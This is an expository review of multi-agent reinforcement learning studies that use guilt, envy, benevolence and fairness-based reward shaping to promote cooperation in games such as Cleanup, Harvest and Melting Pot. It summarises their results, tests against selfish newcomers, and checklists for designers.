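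The table shows both cases with *c* = 1, *d* = 2, an effective β of 2, α = 1 and κ = 3.

| Share cooperating | Guilt: cooperator | Guilt: defector | Envy: cooperator | Envy: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under guilt, defecting is better when few agents cooperate and cooperating is better when many do, so a group can settle at either extreme, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under envy, cooperating is better until more than half the group cooperates, then defecting is better, so the group settles in the middle. This agrees with the experiments, where guilt led to cooperation only when most of the group felt it, while a single envious agent could be enough to start cooperation.

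The argument explains the pattern better than it predicts it. For envy, it rests on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors, which is most of what has to be shown. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons for this assumption. Agents may avoid the punisher by behaving cooperatively, as in Harvest, and punishers may avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. To explain why the two games differ, they add that agents in Cleanup first learn behaviour that produces several cooperators, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect. A designer with a new game would have to observe early training to know which case applied. A reviewer of the paper also questioned the straight lines. The lines follow from holding *c* and *d* fixed, but in the measured diagrams for whole episodes, payoffs change with the number of cooperators.

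### Whether guilt and envy repress competition

We can judge whether guilt and envy repress competition by calculating what an agent gains when it takes 1 from its partner. A selfish agent gains 1. An agent that is ahead gains 1 − 2β, because the transfer widens the gap by 2, so it no longer gains if β is above 1/2. An agent that is behind gains 1 + 2α, which is 11 when α is 5.

Guilt is therefore a limited form of repression. Like equal division in Frank's model, it removes the benefit of getting further ahead, but it affects an agent only once that agent is ahead.

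Envy makes an agent more competitive because the agent benefits when others lose, even if it gains nothing itself, as in the Take game. Envy can repress competition only indirectly, by giving the agent a motive to punish others until they no longer benefit from overeating. This corresponds to policing in Frank's model, but Frank's policing divides what the group produces more equally, so the only loss is the effort of policing. The beam instead destroys 50 of the target's reward without giving it to anyone else.

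Envy is also an unreliable motive for policing, because the penalty depends on who is ahead rather than on who has harmed the group. In Harvest, these are often the same agent, since an agent that eats too much gets ahead. But envious agents would impose the same fines on an agent that is ahead because it is more skilful or has a better position. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines groups with unequal agents, where this becomes a serious problem.

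How a designer should set α and β depends on whether agents can punish each other. If they can't, envy only further reduces an agent's reward for cooperating with a defector, so the designer should set α to zero and tune only β. If they can, one envious agent may protect a shared resource, but the designer should count the reward lost to fines as well as the apples collected. Giving the fined reward to the rest of the group would avoid that loss. But agents could then gain reward by fining others that had done nothing wrong, so the designer would have to test whether the fines still fell on those that overate.

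## Unequal agents, hidden rewards and who does the work

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign of selfish behavior. This works only if agents that behave alike receive similar rewards. When some agents receive more for the same work, or can do more with the same action, a gap remains even if everyone cooperates, so the method penalizes agents that have done nothing wrong. It also requires each agent to know the others' rewards, which agents with different owners may not disclose.

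### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a prior conviction

*Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues, gives the example of two prisoners whose sentences are written as negative payoffs. Player 2 has a prior conviction, which adds five years to its sentence in every outcome.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Gap | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
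| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The extra years make no difference to a selfish player, who saves one year by defecting in any case, but they distort a comparison of payoffs. When both cooperate, player 2 serves five more years than player 1. If player 2 defects, its own sentence falls by one year and player 1's rises by two, so the gap shrinks to two years. With an envy weight of α, player 2's utility goes from −6 − 5α to −5 − 2α. Envy therefore raises player 2's gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, whether player 1 cooperates or defects. Guilt has no effect on player 2, because player 2 is never ahead.

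Player 1 is always ahead, so guilt restrains it, and if its β is above 1/3, it cooperates whatever player 2 does. Without the conviction, two players with a β above 1/3 could settle on mutual cooperation, but with it the only equilibrium is for player 1 to cooperate and player 2 to defect, and the pair serves eight years instead of seven.

The last column rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. This removes the gap at mutual cooperation. If player 2 defects against a cooperator, it now comes out ahead by 1, so guilt can discourage defection. But the designer has to choose the weights again. Rescaling has turned a lead of three years into a lead of 1, so β must now exceed 1 to have the effect that 1/3 had before.

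### Three corrections for unequal agents

For games with many steps, Demir and colleagues make three changes to inequity aversion. They make the same changes to social value orientation with a target of 45°, which also pushes agents towards equal rewards.

- They rescale each agent's smoothed reward *e* to (*e* − *e*<sub>min</sub>) / (*e*<sub>max</sub> − *e*<sub>min</sub>), using the lowest and highest values that the agent has reached so far.
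- They multiply each agent's social weights by a factor φ, which is meant to be larger for agents whose actions affect the others more.
- They replace global information with local exchange. An agent learns the rescaled reward of every agent in view, and copies from those agents their most recent estimates for agents out of view.

They trained independent Q-learners on several unequal versions of Coins, with two agents, and Harvest, with ten, repeating the training ten times for each version. In one version of each game, half the agents received a reward of 1.5 per item and the other half 0.5. They used Schelling diagrams to confirm that both types of agent still got more reward by defecting.

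In Coins, agents without a social term took coins of either colour, and their average return fell to about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well on the agent that received larger rewards. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own colour.

In Harvest, under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind. By the formula, though, each apple a low-reward agent ate would have narrowed the gap, so standing still looks more like a failure to learn than a policy that benefited the agent.

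Social value orientation led to a different problem, in which low-reward agents aimed the beam at high-reward agents, since removing one for 25 steps reduces the difference in reward. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. With the corrections, the low-reward agents took part in the harvest and no longer targeted the others.

Two further versions gave all agents the same rewards but different abilities. Some agents in Harvest had a wider beam, and one agent in Coins could change which colour appeared next by taking its partner's coin. The corrected methods again produced more cooperation, or produced it sooner.

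Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only as a package, so their results don't show which ones mattered. They also set φ by hand. For inequity aversion it ranged from 4 to 13.5, and the agent that could change the coin supply got a factor of 8 while its ordinary partner got 13.5. A designer therefore can't work out which numbers to use from the principle that influential agents should have larger weights. Rescaling also has a weakness. The range reflects an agent's past performance rather than its potential, so an agent that has never earned much looks fully successful after one modest run of apples.

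Local exchange removes the need for a central record of rewards, but the agents must still report honestly how well they are doing.

### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tried to do without that disclosure. People don't observe how rewarding an experience is for somebody else, but they can see what happened and imagine themselves in that person's place. The agents do something similar:

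1. Each agent trains a reward model on its own experience. The model predicts a reward from what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. During training, the agent also receives the other agents' observations and actions, but not their rewards. It applies its model to them, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in their place.
3. It adds these estimates up into smoothed rewards and compares them with its own, as in ordinary inequity aversion.

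The estimates can match the true rewards only if every agent earns the same reward for the same event and each agent's observation is centred on itself.

Smoothed rewards count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river seems poor. To address this, Mohamed and colleagues also add a look-ahead, in which the agent uses its own estimate of future reward to value the other agent's position. They multiply that value by (1 − γ) / (1 − γλ) to put it on the same scale as the smoothed reward. An agent that earns *g* at every step has a future value of *g* / (1 − γ) and a smoothed reward of *g* / (1 − γλ), so the multiplication makes them equal.

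Besides inequity aversion, they tested benevolence, where an agent gains whenever the others' average smoothed reward rises, no matter who is ahead. For benevolence, the estimates generally worked better in the policy update than in the reward. Used in the policy update, they make an action more likely if the other agents' situations turned out better than the agent expected.

The table gives averages over eight training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

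| Learner | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: Nash welfare | Cleanup: poorest | Harvest: total | Harvest: Nash welfare | Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 37 | 5 | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 271 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 657 | 6 | 1 |
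| Benevolence, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 416 | 36 | 9 |

### The 2018 agent with a newer algorithm

The second row shows the agent of Hughes and colleagues, retrained with PPO instead of A3C. It failed in Harvest, where its average total of −1,935 is possible only if agents keep firing the fining beam, since each hit lowers the group's total by 51. The runs differed widely, as the average has a 95 per cent margin of ±4,576. Eight runs would give that margin if seven ended near zero and one near −15,500, which corresponds to about 300 hits per episode. This fits Mohamed and colleagues' description of agents that either almost stopped harvesting or fought.

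The failure shows that the method is fragile when the algorithm and the group change, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding that envy can protect an orchard. Hughes and colleagues found that one envious agent in a group of five was enough, whereas all seven agents here were inequity-averse.

In Cleanup, the same agent collected almost four times as much as a selfish learner but less than most of the alternatives. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards reduced how much it collected. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, so agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating, and tuning then selected a weak penalty.

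The group with estimates did better, but hiding the rewards doesn't fully explain why. With five agents, adding the look-ahead doubled the total, so the estimates alone must have yielded about 680 apples, fewer than the true rewards did. With seven agents, however, the estimates yielded 1,069 apples without the look-ahead and 1,006 with it, while the true rewards yielded only 345. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate each comparison and that a larger group makes more comparisons, but they haven't isolated the cause. The compared agents also had different penalty weights.

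Estimation worked least well in Harvest. There the reward model used image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the beam's large penalty dominated what the model learned. Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards still earned twice the total reward of selfish agents, and on average they ate their apples about four times later in the episode.

### Eaters and cleaners

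The most productive Cleanup group in the table, with 1,530 apples, is the one from an earlier section in which two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The poorer of those two earned nothing throughout training. The richest agent in the group ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing.

Benevolent agents, like agents with a common reward, have no reason to take turns. Once one agent has learned to clean well and another to harvest well, swapping roles would lower the total reward until each had learned the other's job. In groups where the poorest agent ended with a return near zero, its return stopped rising within the first two million of five million training steps.

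Mohamed and colleagues compared nine kinds of learner with a social term. In eight of them, the two poorest agents did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning, compared with the 40 per cent they would do if all five agents shared it equally. The exception was inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead, where the two poorest did 51 per cent and each of the five agents ate about a fifth of the apples.

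With five agents, the group that shared the work collected 12 per cent less than the most productive group. With seven, the gap was much larger. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 2,609 apples, but two of them got nothing. The group that divided the work most evenly collected 1,069, and its poorest agent got 116.

In Harvest no agent has to clean, but benevolence with true rewards still produced a monopoly, in which one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Nash welfare needs careful interpretation in this game because the highest value, 42, came from a control whose agents ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled.

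### Sharing a job that only some can do

Sometimes an equal division within one episode is impossible. In Escape Room, a third game that Mohamed and colleagues used, an agent gets a reward of −1 for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull in the same step, a door opens and every agent standing at it receives 10. The best total is 17, reached when three agents pull and the other two stand at the door (2 × 10 − 3). Several of the groups reached this total, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

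Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a running average of its estimates of what every agent had earned in past episodes. The program reduced the gains of an agent that had been ahead. In groups of five inequity-averse agents, the agents now took turns at the lever in all eight runs, and the poorest agent earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell to about 13.

The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, and exactly three of the five pull in only 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18 per cent of cases. Showing the agents their own standing didn't help, and neither did a shared ledger of true returns. The agents could see who had pulled in the past but had no way to coordinate who would pull next.

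The ledger of past inequality brought no clear benefit in Cleanup, where Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 settings. Agents in Cleanup can divide the cleaning within an episode, so a method that makes them do so is a better remedy than the ledger.

### A partial view and different tastes

Each agent's window covered the whole map in these experiments. When Mohamed and colleagues repeated them with a window of 15 by 15 squares, agents using inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead, which had been the fairest method in Cleanup, collected nothing.

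The reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the true rewards, so they were not the problem. Removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards lowered their total from 573 to zero. When agents see only a small window of the map, another agent's observation shows an area that the observer may never have learned to value from that position. The look-ahead then makes the observer appear to be ahead when it isn't, and guilt leads it to give up apples to close the gap.

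Benevolence in the policy update was more robust. It kept its total of about 1,280 apples, and adding memory to the network raised the total to 1,725 and produced the highest Nash welfare of any learner. A wrong valuation in the policy update adds noise to the credit for an action but doesn't penalise the agent for being ahead. Designers should therefore tune and test these methods with agents that observe what they will be able to observe in use.

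Mohamed and colleagues also let two of the five Cleanup agents earn 2 per apple instead of 1. An agent can't tell from its own experience that others earn a different amount, so it values everyone's apples at its own rate. The poorest agent was still better off in groups that used these estimates than in groups that used true rewards. In every group, the agents that earned 2 per apple ate about as many apples as the others and ended with twice the return.

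This error could even be useful. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest with unequal rewards, a low-reward agent using its own reward model would estimate that a high-reward agent gets only 0.5 per apple. If both harvested the same amount, their rewards would then look equal to the low-reward agent without any rescaling. Nobody has tested this, and it would not help when agents have unequal abilities, because agents that behave alike would still collect different amounts.

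### Combining altruism with fairness

Benevolence raises the total and neglects its division, while inequity aversion cares about the division and can be satisfied when everyone has nothing. Wei, Ogura and colleagues combine the two in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, released in July 2026. For two agents, the utility is

u = [ a R<sub>self</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) R<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup> ]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

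where R is an agent's discounted reward from the present step onwards, *a* is the weight on its own reward, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, as in reward exchange, and lower values favour equal returns. (The text describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but the formula gives that meaning to ρ = 1.)

In Cleanup, *a* was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2. The table shows how an agent with *a* = 0.3 values three ways to divide 20 apples.

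| Own return | Partner's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

With the weighted sum, an agent this generous would clean all day and eat nothing, but at ρ = 0.2 it strongly prefers the equal split to either extreme. Unlike a pure penalty for inequality, the utility doubles when both returns double.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with an actor-critic algorithm on a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times.

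| Learner | Reward per step | Equality | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Common reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Pairs with a common reward cleaned nearly as much as pairs with the combined preference but earned little more than half as much. In all ten common-reward runs, one agent cleaned and the other ate. Both agents were rewarded for the pair's total, so this was a failure to find a better policy and not a conflict of interest. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. The unreliable beam may have encouraged this, because with a normal beam both cleaned in only six.

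Increasing the agents' altruism led to more cleaning, but when agents put very little weight on their own reward, the division of cleaning became highly unequal again. Increasing their dislike of inequality spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total amount.

In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a common reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Altruism accounted for most of this advantage, because equality was high under every method. Wei and colleagues trained each method in Harvest with only one random seed, so the evidence is weak. Their agents also need to know each other's rewards and tend not to punish free riders.

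### Proportional fairness

Another way to favour equal returns is to add up their logarithms. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, have agent *i* maximise

log V<sub>i</sub> + w × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> log V<sub>j</sub>

where V<sub>j</sub> is the expected return of agent *j* and *w* is the weight on the others. At *w* = 1, all agents share one objective, and maximising it also maximises the product of their returns, the quantity behind Nash welfare. Raising an agent's return from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 100 to 200. In the policy update, the program divides the effect of an action on each agent by that agent's expected return, so a change of one apple counts most for the agents that have least.

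Taking logarithms also solves part of the problem of unequal rewards. If an agent receives half as much reward as the others for everything it does, the logarithm of its return is lower by a constant, which affects no agent's choices. The designer doesn't need to estimate each agent's range of returns. A fixed handicap, such as the five extra years, does not cancel this way. The method also requires all returns to be positive.

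The choice of zero point therefore matters. In a two-player dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

w > (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section has a payoff of 0, so the designer must first add a constant to every payoff. Adding 1 gives T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1, and *w* must then exceed 0.16 for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium unless *w* exceeds 0.76. Adding 10 instead raises the first threshold to 0.28, although the players face the same choices.

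Xu and colleagues tested the objective in Cleanup with seven agents that had separate networks. With the sum of logarithms, the group collected about 120 apples per episode and divided them fairly evenly. With the ordinary sum, the group's total levelled off near 40 apples, and only two agents collected any.

Episodes lasted 100 steps and training lasted 300,000, a fraction of what Mohamed and colleagues used, so agents trained on the ordinary sum might have caught up with more training. Apples also regrew so quickly that seven agents hardly competed for them, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. When they varied *w*, 0.7 gave the most apples, and *w* = 1 did worst on both total and equality. As with reward exchange, agents learned better when their own returns were given some extra weight.

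### Contracts for agents with hidden abilities

Unlike these methods, which change the agents' objectives, *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) changes what the agents receive. It adds a principal, a learning agent that offers the others a contract. At each step the principal sets one share, the same for all agents. An agent that accepts keeps that share of what it produces and loses a fixed amount of reward for acting. The principal takes the rest of the output. Each agent has a hidden skill level that multiplies its output.

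A principal that maximizes only its own income offers agents barely enough to cover their costs. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from its objective for the variance in wealth among all parties. The variance has to include the principal's own wealth, or the principal could avoid the penalty by leaving every agent with nothing.

A principal that offers every agent the same share can still help a less skilled agent, because it can change the share from step to step and offer more when that agent is about to produce something. The principal has to learn more slowly than the agents. Otherwise, as Tłuczek and colleagues explain, it would cut the share to zero before the agents had learned to refuse bad offers.

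The test used a two-agent version of Coins in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, both multiplied by the agent's skill.

| Arrangement | Equality | Total wealth | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 0.952 | 44.6 | 18.0 |
| Selfish principal | 0.200 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share | 0.947 | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Principal with variance penalty | 0.992 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

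The variance penalty gave the most equal result without lowering the total. An alternative that rewarded the principal for the agents' output was harder to tune, with a total of 43.0 at one setting and 21.2 at the next.

However, the agents themselves were better off without a principal. Without one, the two agents divided 44.6, and the poorer had 18.0. With the fair contract, the two agents and the principal divided 45.5 almost equally, or about 15 each. Such a contract is worth having if somebody must run the system and take a share anyway, or if the agents would do badly alone, though in this game they did not. Equalizing wealth also means that an agent that works harder than the others gets no more for it.

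### Checks before comparing rewards

A designer who plans to compare agents' rewards can work through four questions.

1. Whose rewards are visible, and who reports them? If one program trains all the agents, it has the true rewards, although in Cleanup these were not always the best input. If agents report their own rewards, those that understate them will attract more help and fewer fines. If agents estimate each other's rewards, the events that pay must be visible in what they observe.
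2. On what scale? Make every type of agent follow the same cooperative policy and compare their returns. Any gap that remains comes from the task and not from defection. Logarithms remove a difference in pay rates, while a fixed handicap calls for rescaling within each agent's range.
3. Over what period? A comparison of past rewards makes cleaners look poor, and a forecast can go wrong when agents see only part of the map. If only some agents can do a job in each episode, compare returns across episodes, and give the agents a way to agree on whose turn it is.
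4. Who bears the cost? Record each agent's unpaid work next to its final return, and report the lowest return as well as the total. If the same agents always do the work, the designer can pay them from the others' rewards or train the group to share it. Sharing cost 12 per cent of the apples with five agents and 59 per cent with seven, so measure the loss at the group size that will be in use.

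## Testing the group against selfish newcomers

Most of the results so far come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. These results show that the agents work well together, but they are weak evidence of how the agents would do with strangers, because the trainer's reward rule applies only to the agents trained under it. A selfish newcomer is an agent that joins a trained group and pursues only its own reward, so it has no reason to hold back. It might belong to another company, or its owner might have retrained it.

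### A resident facing a fixed defector

Suppose a trained resident plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section with a newcomer that always defects. If the resident cooperates, it earns 0 and the newcomer earns 4. If it defects, both earn 1. The resident's choice depends on which of these two outcomes it prefers.

| Resident's preference | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Resident then earns | Newcomer earns |
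|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rewards weighted equally | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Inequity aversion | −4α | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that weights both rewards equally goes on cooperating and earns nothing. More training doesn't help, because cooperating already gives it the higher weighted reward. A defector can exploit any agent that puts a weight above 1/4 on the other player's reward, the same threshold at which reward exchange made cooperation the dominant action.

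The inequity-averse agent defects at any level of envy, even none, because it prefers a payoff of 1 to 0. Defecting protects the agent but ends cooperation. In a pair, this hurts only the partner that defected, but in a larger group it also hurts the members that still cooperate.

These scores predict how a resident will behave if it can keep learning or recognise a defector. Developers often freeze a policy when training ends, so it keeps the behaviour it learned with its training partners. An inequity-averse agent that never met a defector in training may therefore keep cooperating too.

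### One newcomer, then several

In the water-supply example, five agents each earn 8 when all of them help. In the table, newcomers that never help replace some of these agents. The remaining agents, or residents, always help because they learned from a common reward.

| Newcomers | Each resident earns | Each newcomer earns | One newcomer would earn by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
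| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

A single newcomer gains 2 by refusing to help and lowers each resident's reward by 1. With three newcomers, the group is so short of helpers that a newcomer would earn more by helping. A selfish agent that learns would discover this and start to help, while a program with a fixed rule against helping would keep refusing. A tester needs to try both kinds of newcomer because they can do very different amounts of damage.

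Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". They infer this because groups learned to cooperate in Cleanup only when guilt was widespread. But their mixed groups contained selfish agents from the start of training, so the result shows that selfish members can prevent cooperation from developing and leaves open how much a newcomer would take from a group that already cooperates.

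### Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests built for this purpose. It gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and cannot know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must work in both cases, among drivers they have never encountered.

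Melting Pot lets a developer train agents freely in a game, then tests them in that game alongside unfamiliar bots. The designers trained each bot to play a role, such as eating apples and never cleaning. The agents cannot update their policies during a test, and only the agents' rewards count towards the score. The agents are called residents when they outnumber the bots and visitors when the bots outnumber them. Another test, universalisation, fills every player's place with a copy of the same trained agent.

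The first release had 21 games and more than 80 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms for a billion steps per game. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a "prosocial" version that learned from the group's shared reward. The table shows the average return per trained agent for the V-MPO algorithm in Clean Up and Harvest and for A3C in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

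| Game | Partners | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Training partners | 0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up | 4 residents, 3 free riders | 0 | 28.4 |
| Harvest: Open | Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest: Open | 14 residents, 2 aggressive harvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 10 residents, 6 aggressive harvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7.1 | 20.0 |
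| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 residents, 2 defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |

The prosocial agents did far better than the selfish ones in all three games when they played with their training partners. In Harvest, two aggressive harvesters among 16 players cut the prosocial agents' return by more than 60 per cent. With six aggressive harvesters, the prosocial agents did worse than selfish agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors among eight players had the same effect. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies in training, which defectors can exploit.

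In Clean Up, the prosocial agents lost 85 per cent of their return but still earned more than selfish agents, which earned nothing in either case. The free riders may not have caused the whole loss. When all seven players were copies of one prosocial agent, each earned only 13.5, which suggests that the agents had specialised as cleaners or eaters. The test draws its four residents at random from the trained agents, so it can leave out the cleaners. In Harvest, copies of one agent earned 65.9 each, as much as the original group, so specialisation doesn't explain the loss there.

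Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones on a different map of Harvest, which has rooms that one agent can defend. Selfish agents earned 99.4 each with their training partners and 91.4 with six aggressive harvesters present, while prosocial agents earned 26.1 and 16.3 in the same conditions. An agent that controls a room keeps what regrows there, so it can harvest sustainably without relying on others to hold back.

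The bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, both on average and in most games. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play properly. A developer who cares about the people or agents outside the group may therefore accept some exploitation.

A later paper, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), warns that policies fitted too closely to their training conditions can be "extremely brittle". Still, not every study that uses these games includes the tests with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) gives all agents the sum of their rewards in four Melting Pot games and evaluates them only with one another, so its good results don't show how the agents would perform with newcomers.

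### What the contests found

A 2023 contest invited outside teams to beat earlier baselines. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final round, which used 51 unseen tests in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents. These rules included a way to tell its own agents from strangers.

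Many of the high-scoring teams did well at the outsiders' expense. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only outsider and then divided the territory between them. The contest ranked teams by their own agents' returns, so they had no incentive to treat outsiders well. Trivedi and colleagues recommend also measuring what the outsiders earn. A group can therefore fail a test with newcomers either by letting them exploit it or by attacking harmless ones.

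One research team used value decomposition to train its agents on the sum of their rewards. The team found that the agents picked up bad habits in the harvesting and cleaning games when no competitors were present, and it trained them alongside other players that collected apples.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues later analysed the entries' abilities in *Beyond the high score* (2025). They used labels for what each test required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, they estimated a success rate for each requirement and a base rate for when a requirement was absent. The high-scoring entries had higher base rates, but some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring entries gained much of their advantage in situations that didn't require cooperation.

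Their model makes this conclusion less certain. It multiplies seven factors, one per requirement, and uses the base rate for every requirement that a test lacks. If a test has only one of the seven, the base rate is used six times and the relevant ability once. A strong entry will therefore tend to have a high base rate, whatever the source of its strength. The contest also found that winners often left strangers worse off, which is more direct evidence.

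A successor contest in 2024 tested language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that teams had to build an agent without knowing the situation it would face or its partners' strategies. Hand-written rules for a particular game are of little use in such a contest.

### Whether cooperative preferences survive selection

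Even if a group can tolerate a few selfish newcomers, selection may make them more common. Developers copy agents that earn more, and firms stop using those that earn less. Suppose part of a population weights both players' rewards equally and always cooperates, the rest always defects, and agents meet at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any partner, so defectors always earn more on average and cooperation disappears.

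Wang and colleagues studied this kind of selection with their evolving reward networks. Besides the random matching described in the first section, they tried assortative matching, which groups cooperative agents with one another. They ranked agents in Cleanup by how long each had cleaned in the previous episode, and in Harvest by how far each agent's return fell below the group's average. Agents with similar ranks then played together.

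| Matching | Reward network | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | Same as without matching |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared by all five players | As high as with assortative matching |

Assortative matching worked only when agents also had a reward network. The matching also needs an honest signal of how cooperative each agent is. A selfish newcomer that knew the ranking rule for Cleanup could clean for one episode, join the most cooperative group and then eat apples in the next. Wang and colleagues point out that agents in such games don't normally have honest signals.

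The shared network worked without any signal because every agent in the game had to have it. This matches a distinction in Frank's model between restraint imposed on all members and restraint held by some. In his group of five unrelated members, all at a competitiveness of 0.8, each has a fitness of 0.2. If one member alone lowers its competitiveness to 0.5, its fitness falls to 0.18 and everyone else's rises to 0.28. If an equal division were imposed on the group, the same change would give all five a fitness of 0.26. When agents have individual reward networks, some can be restrained while others are not, and restraint then survives only if matching keeps the selfish agents away. With a shared network, an agent with a selfish reward can never enter the game, so the design's success doesn't show how the group would cope with a selfish newcomer.

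### Inequity aversion in competition with selfishness

In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for inequity aversion. Agents bargain in pairs over 10 units of a good, and each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players value their own share minus 0.25 times the difference between the two shares.

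Players in the model choose according to their preferences, but each type spreads according to the goods it obtains. Partners bargain repeatedly and learn by fictitious play, meaning each chooses its best reply to the demands the other has made so far. In this model, fair-minded players take over the population from any starting share above zero, as long as the type that obtains more goods grows faster.

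The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose a player expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player should demand 5 if it thinks the chance of its partner demanding 5 is above one half, and otherwise settle for 2.5. A fair-minded player likes unequal deals less, so it should hold out for 5 whenever that chance is above 29 per cent. It is also less attracted to demanding 7.5 itself.

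But bargaining isn't a social dilemma. Two selfish players can settle on equal shares, and neither then gains by changing its demand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gains by defecting, so Torsell's result can't show that inequity aversion would survive there.

Suppose pairs play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two inequity-averse players always cooperate with each other, but an inequity-averse player loses ten rounds to a selfish partner before it learns to defect.

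| | Against an inequity-averse partner | Against a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse player earns per round | 3 | 0.9 |
| Selfish player earns per round | 1.3 | 1 |

Inequity-averse players then earn more on average than selfish ones once they make up about 6 per cent of the population, because they gain much more from one another than they lose to selfish partners. This result depends on playing in pairs, where an agent can treat each partner differently. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning because of one free rider also deprives the cooperators of apples.

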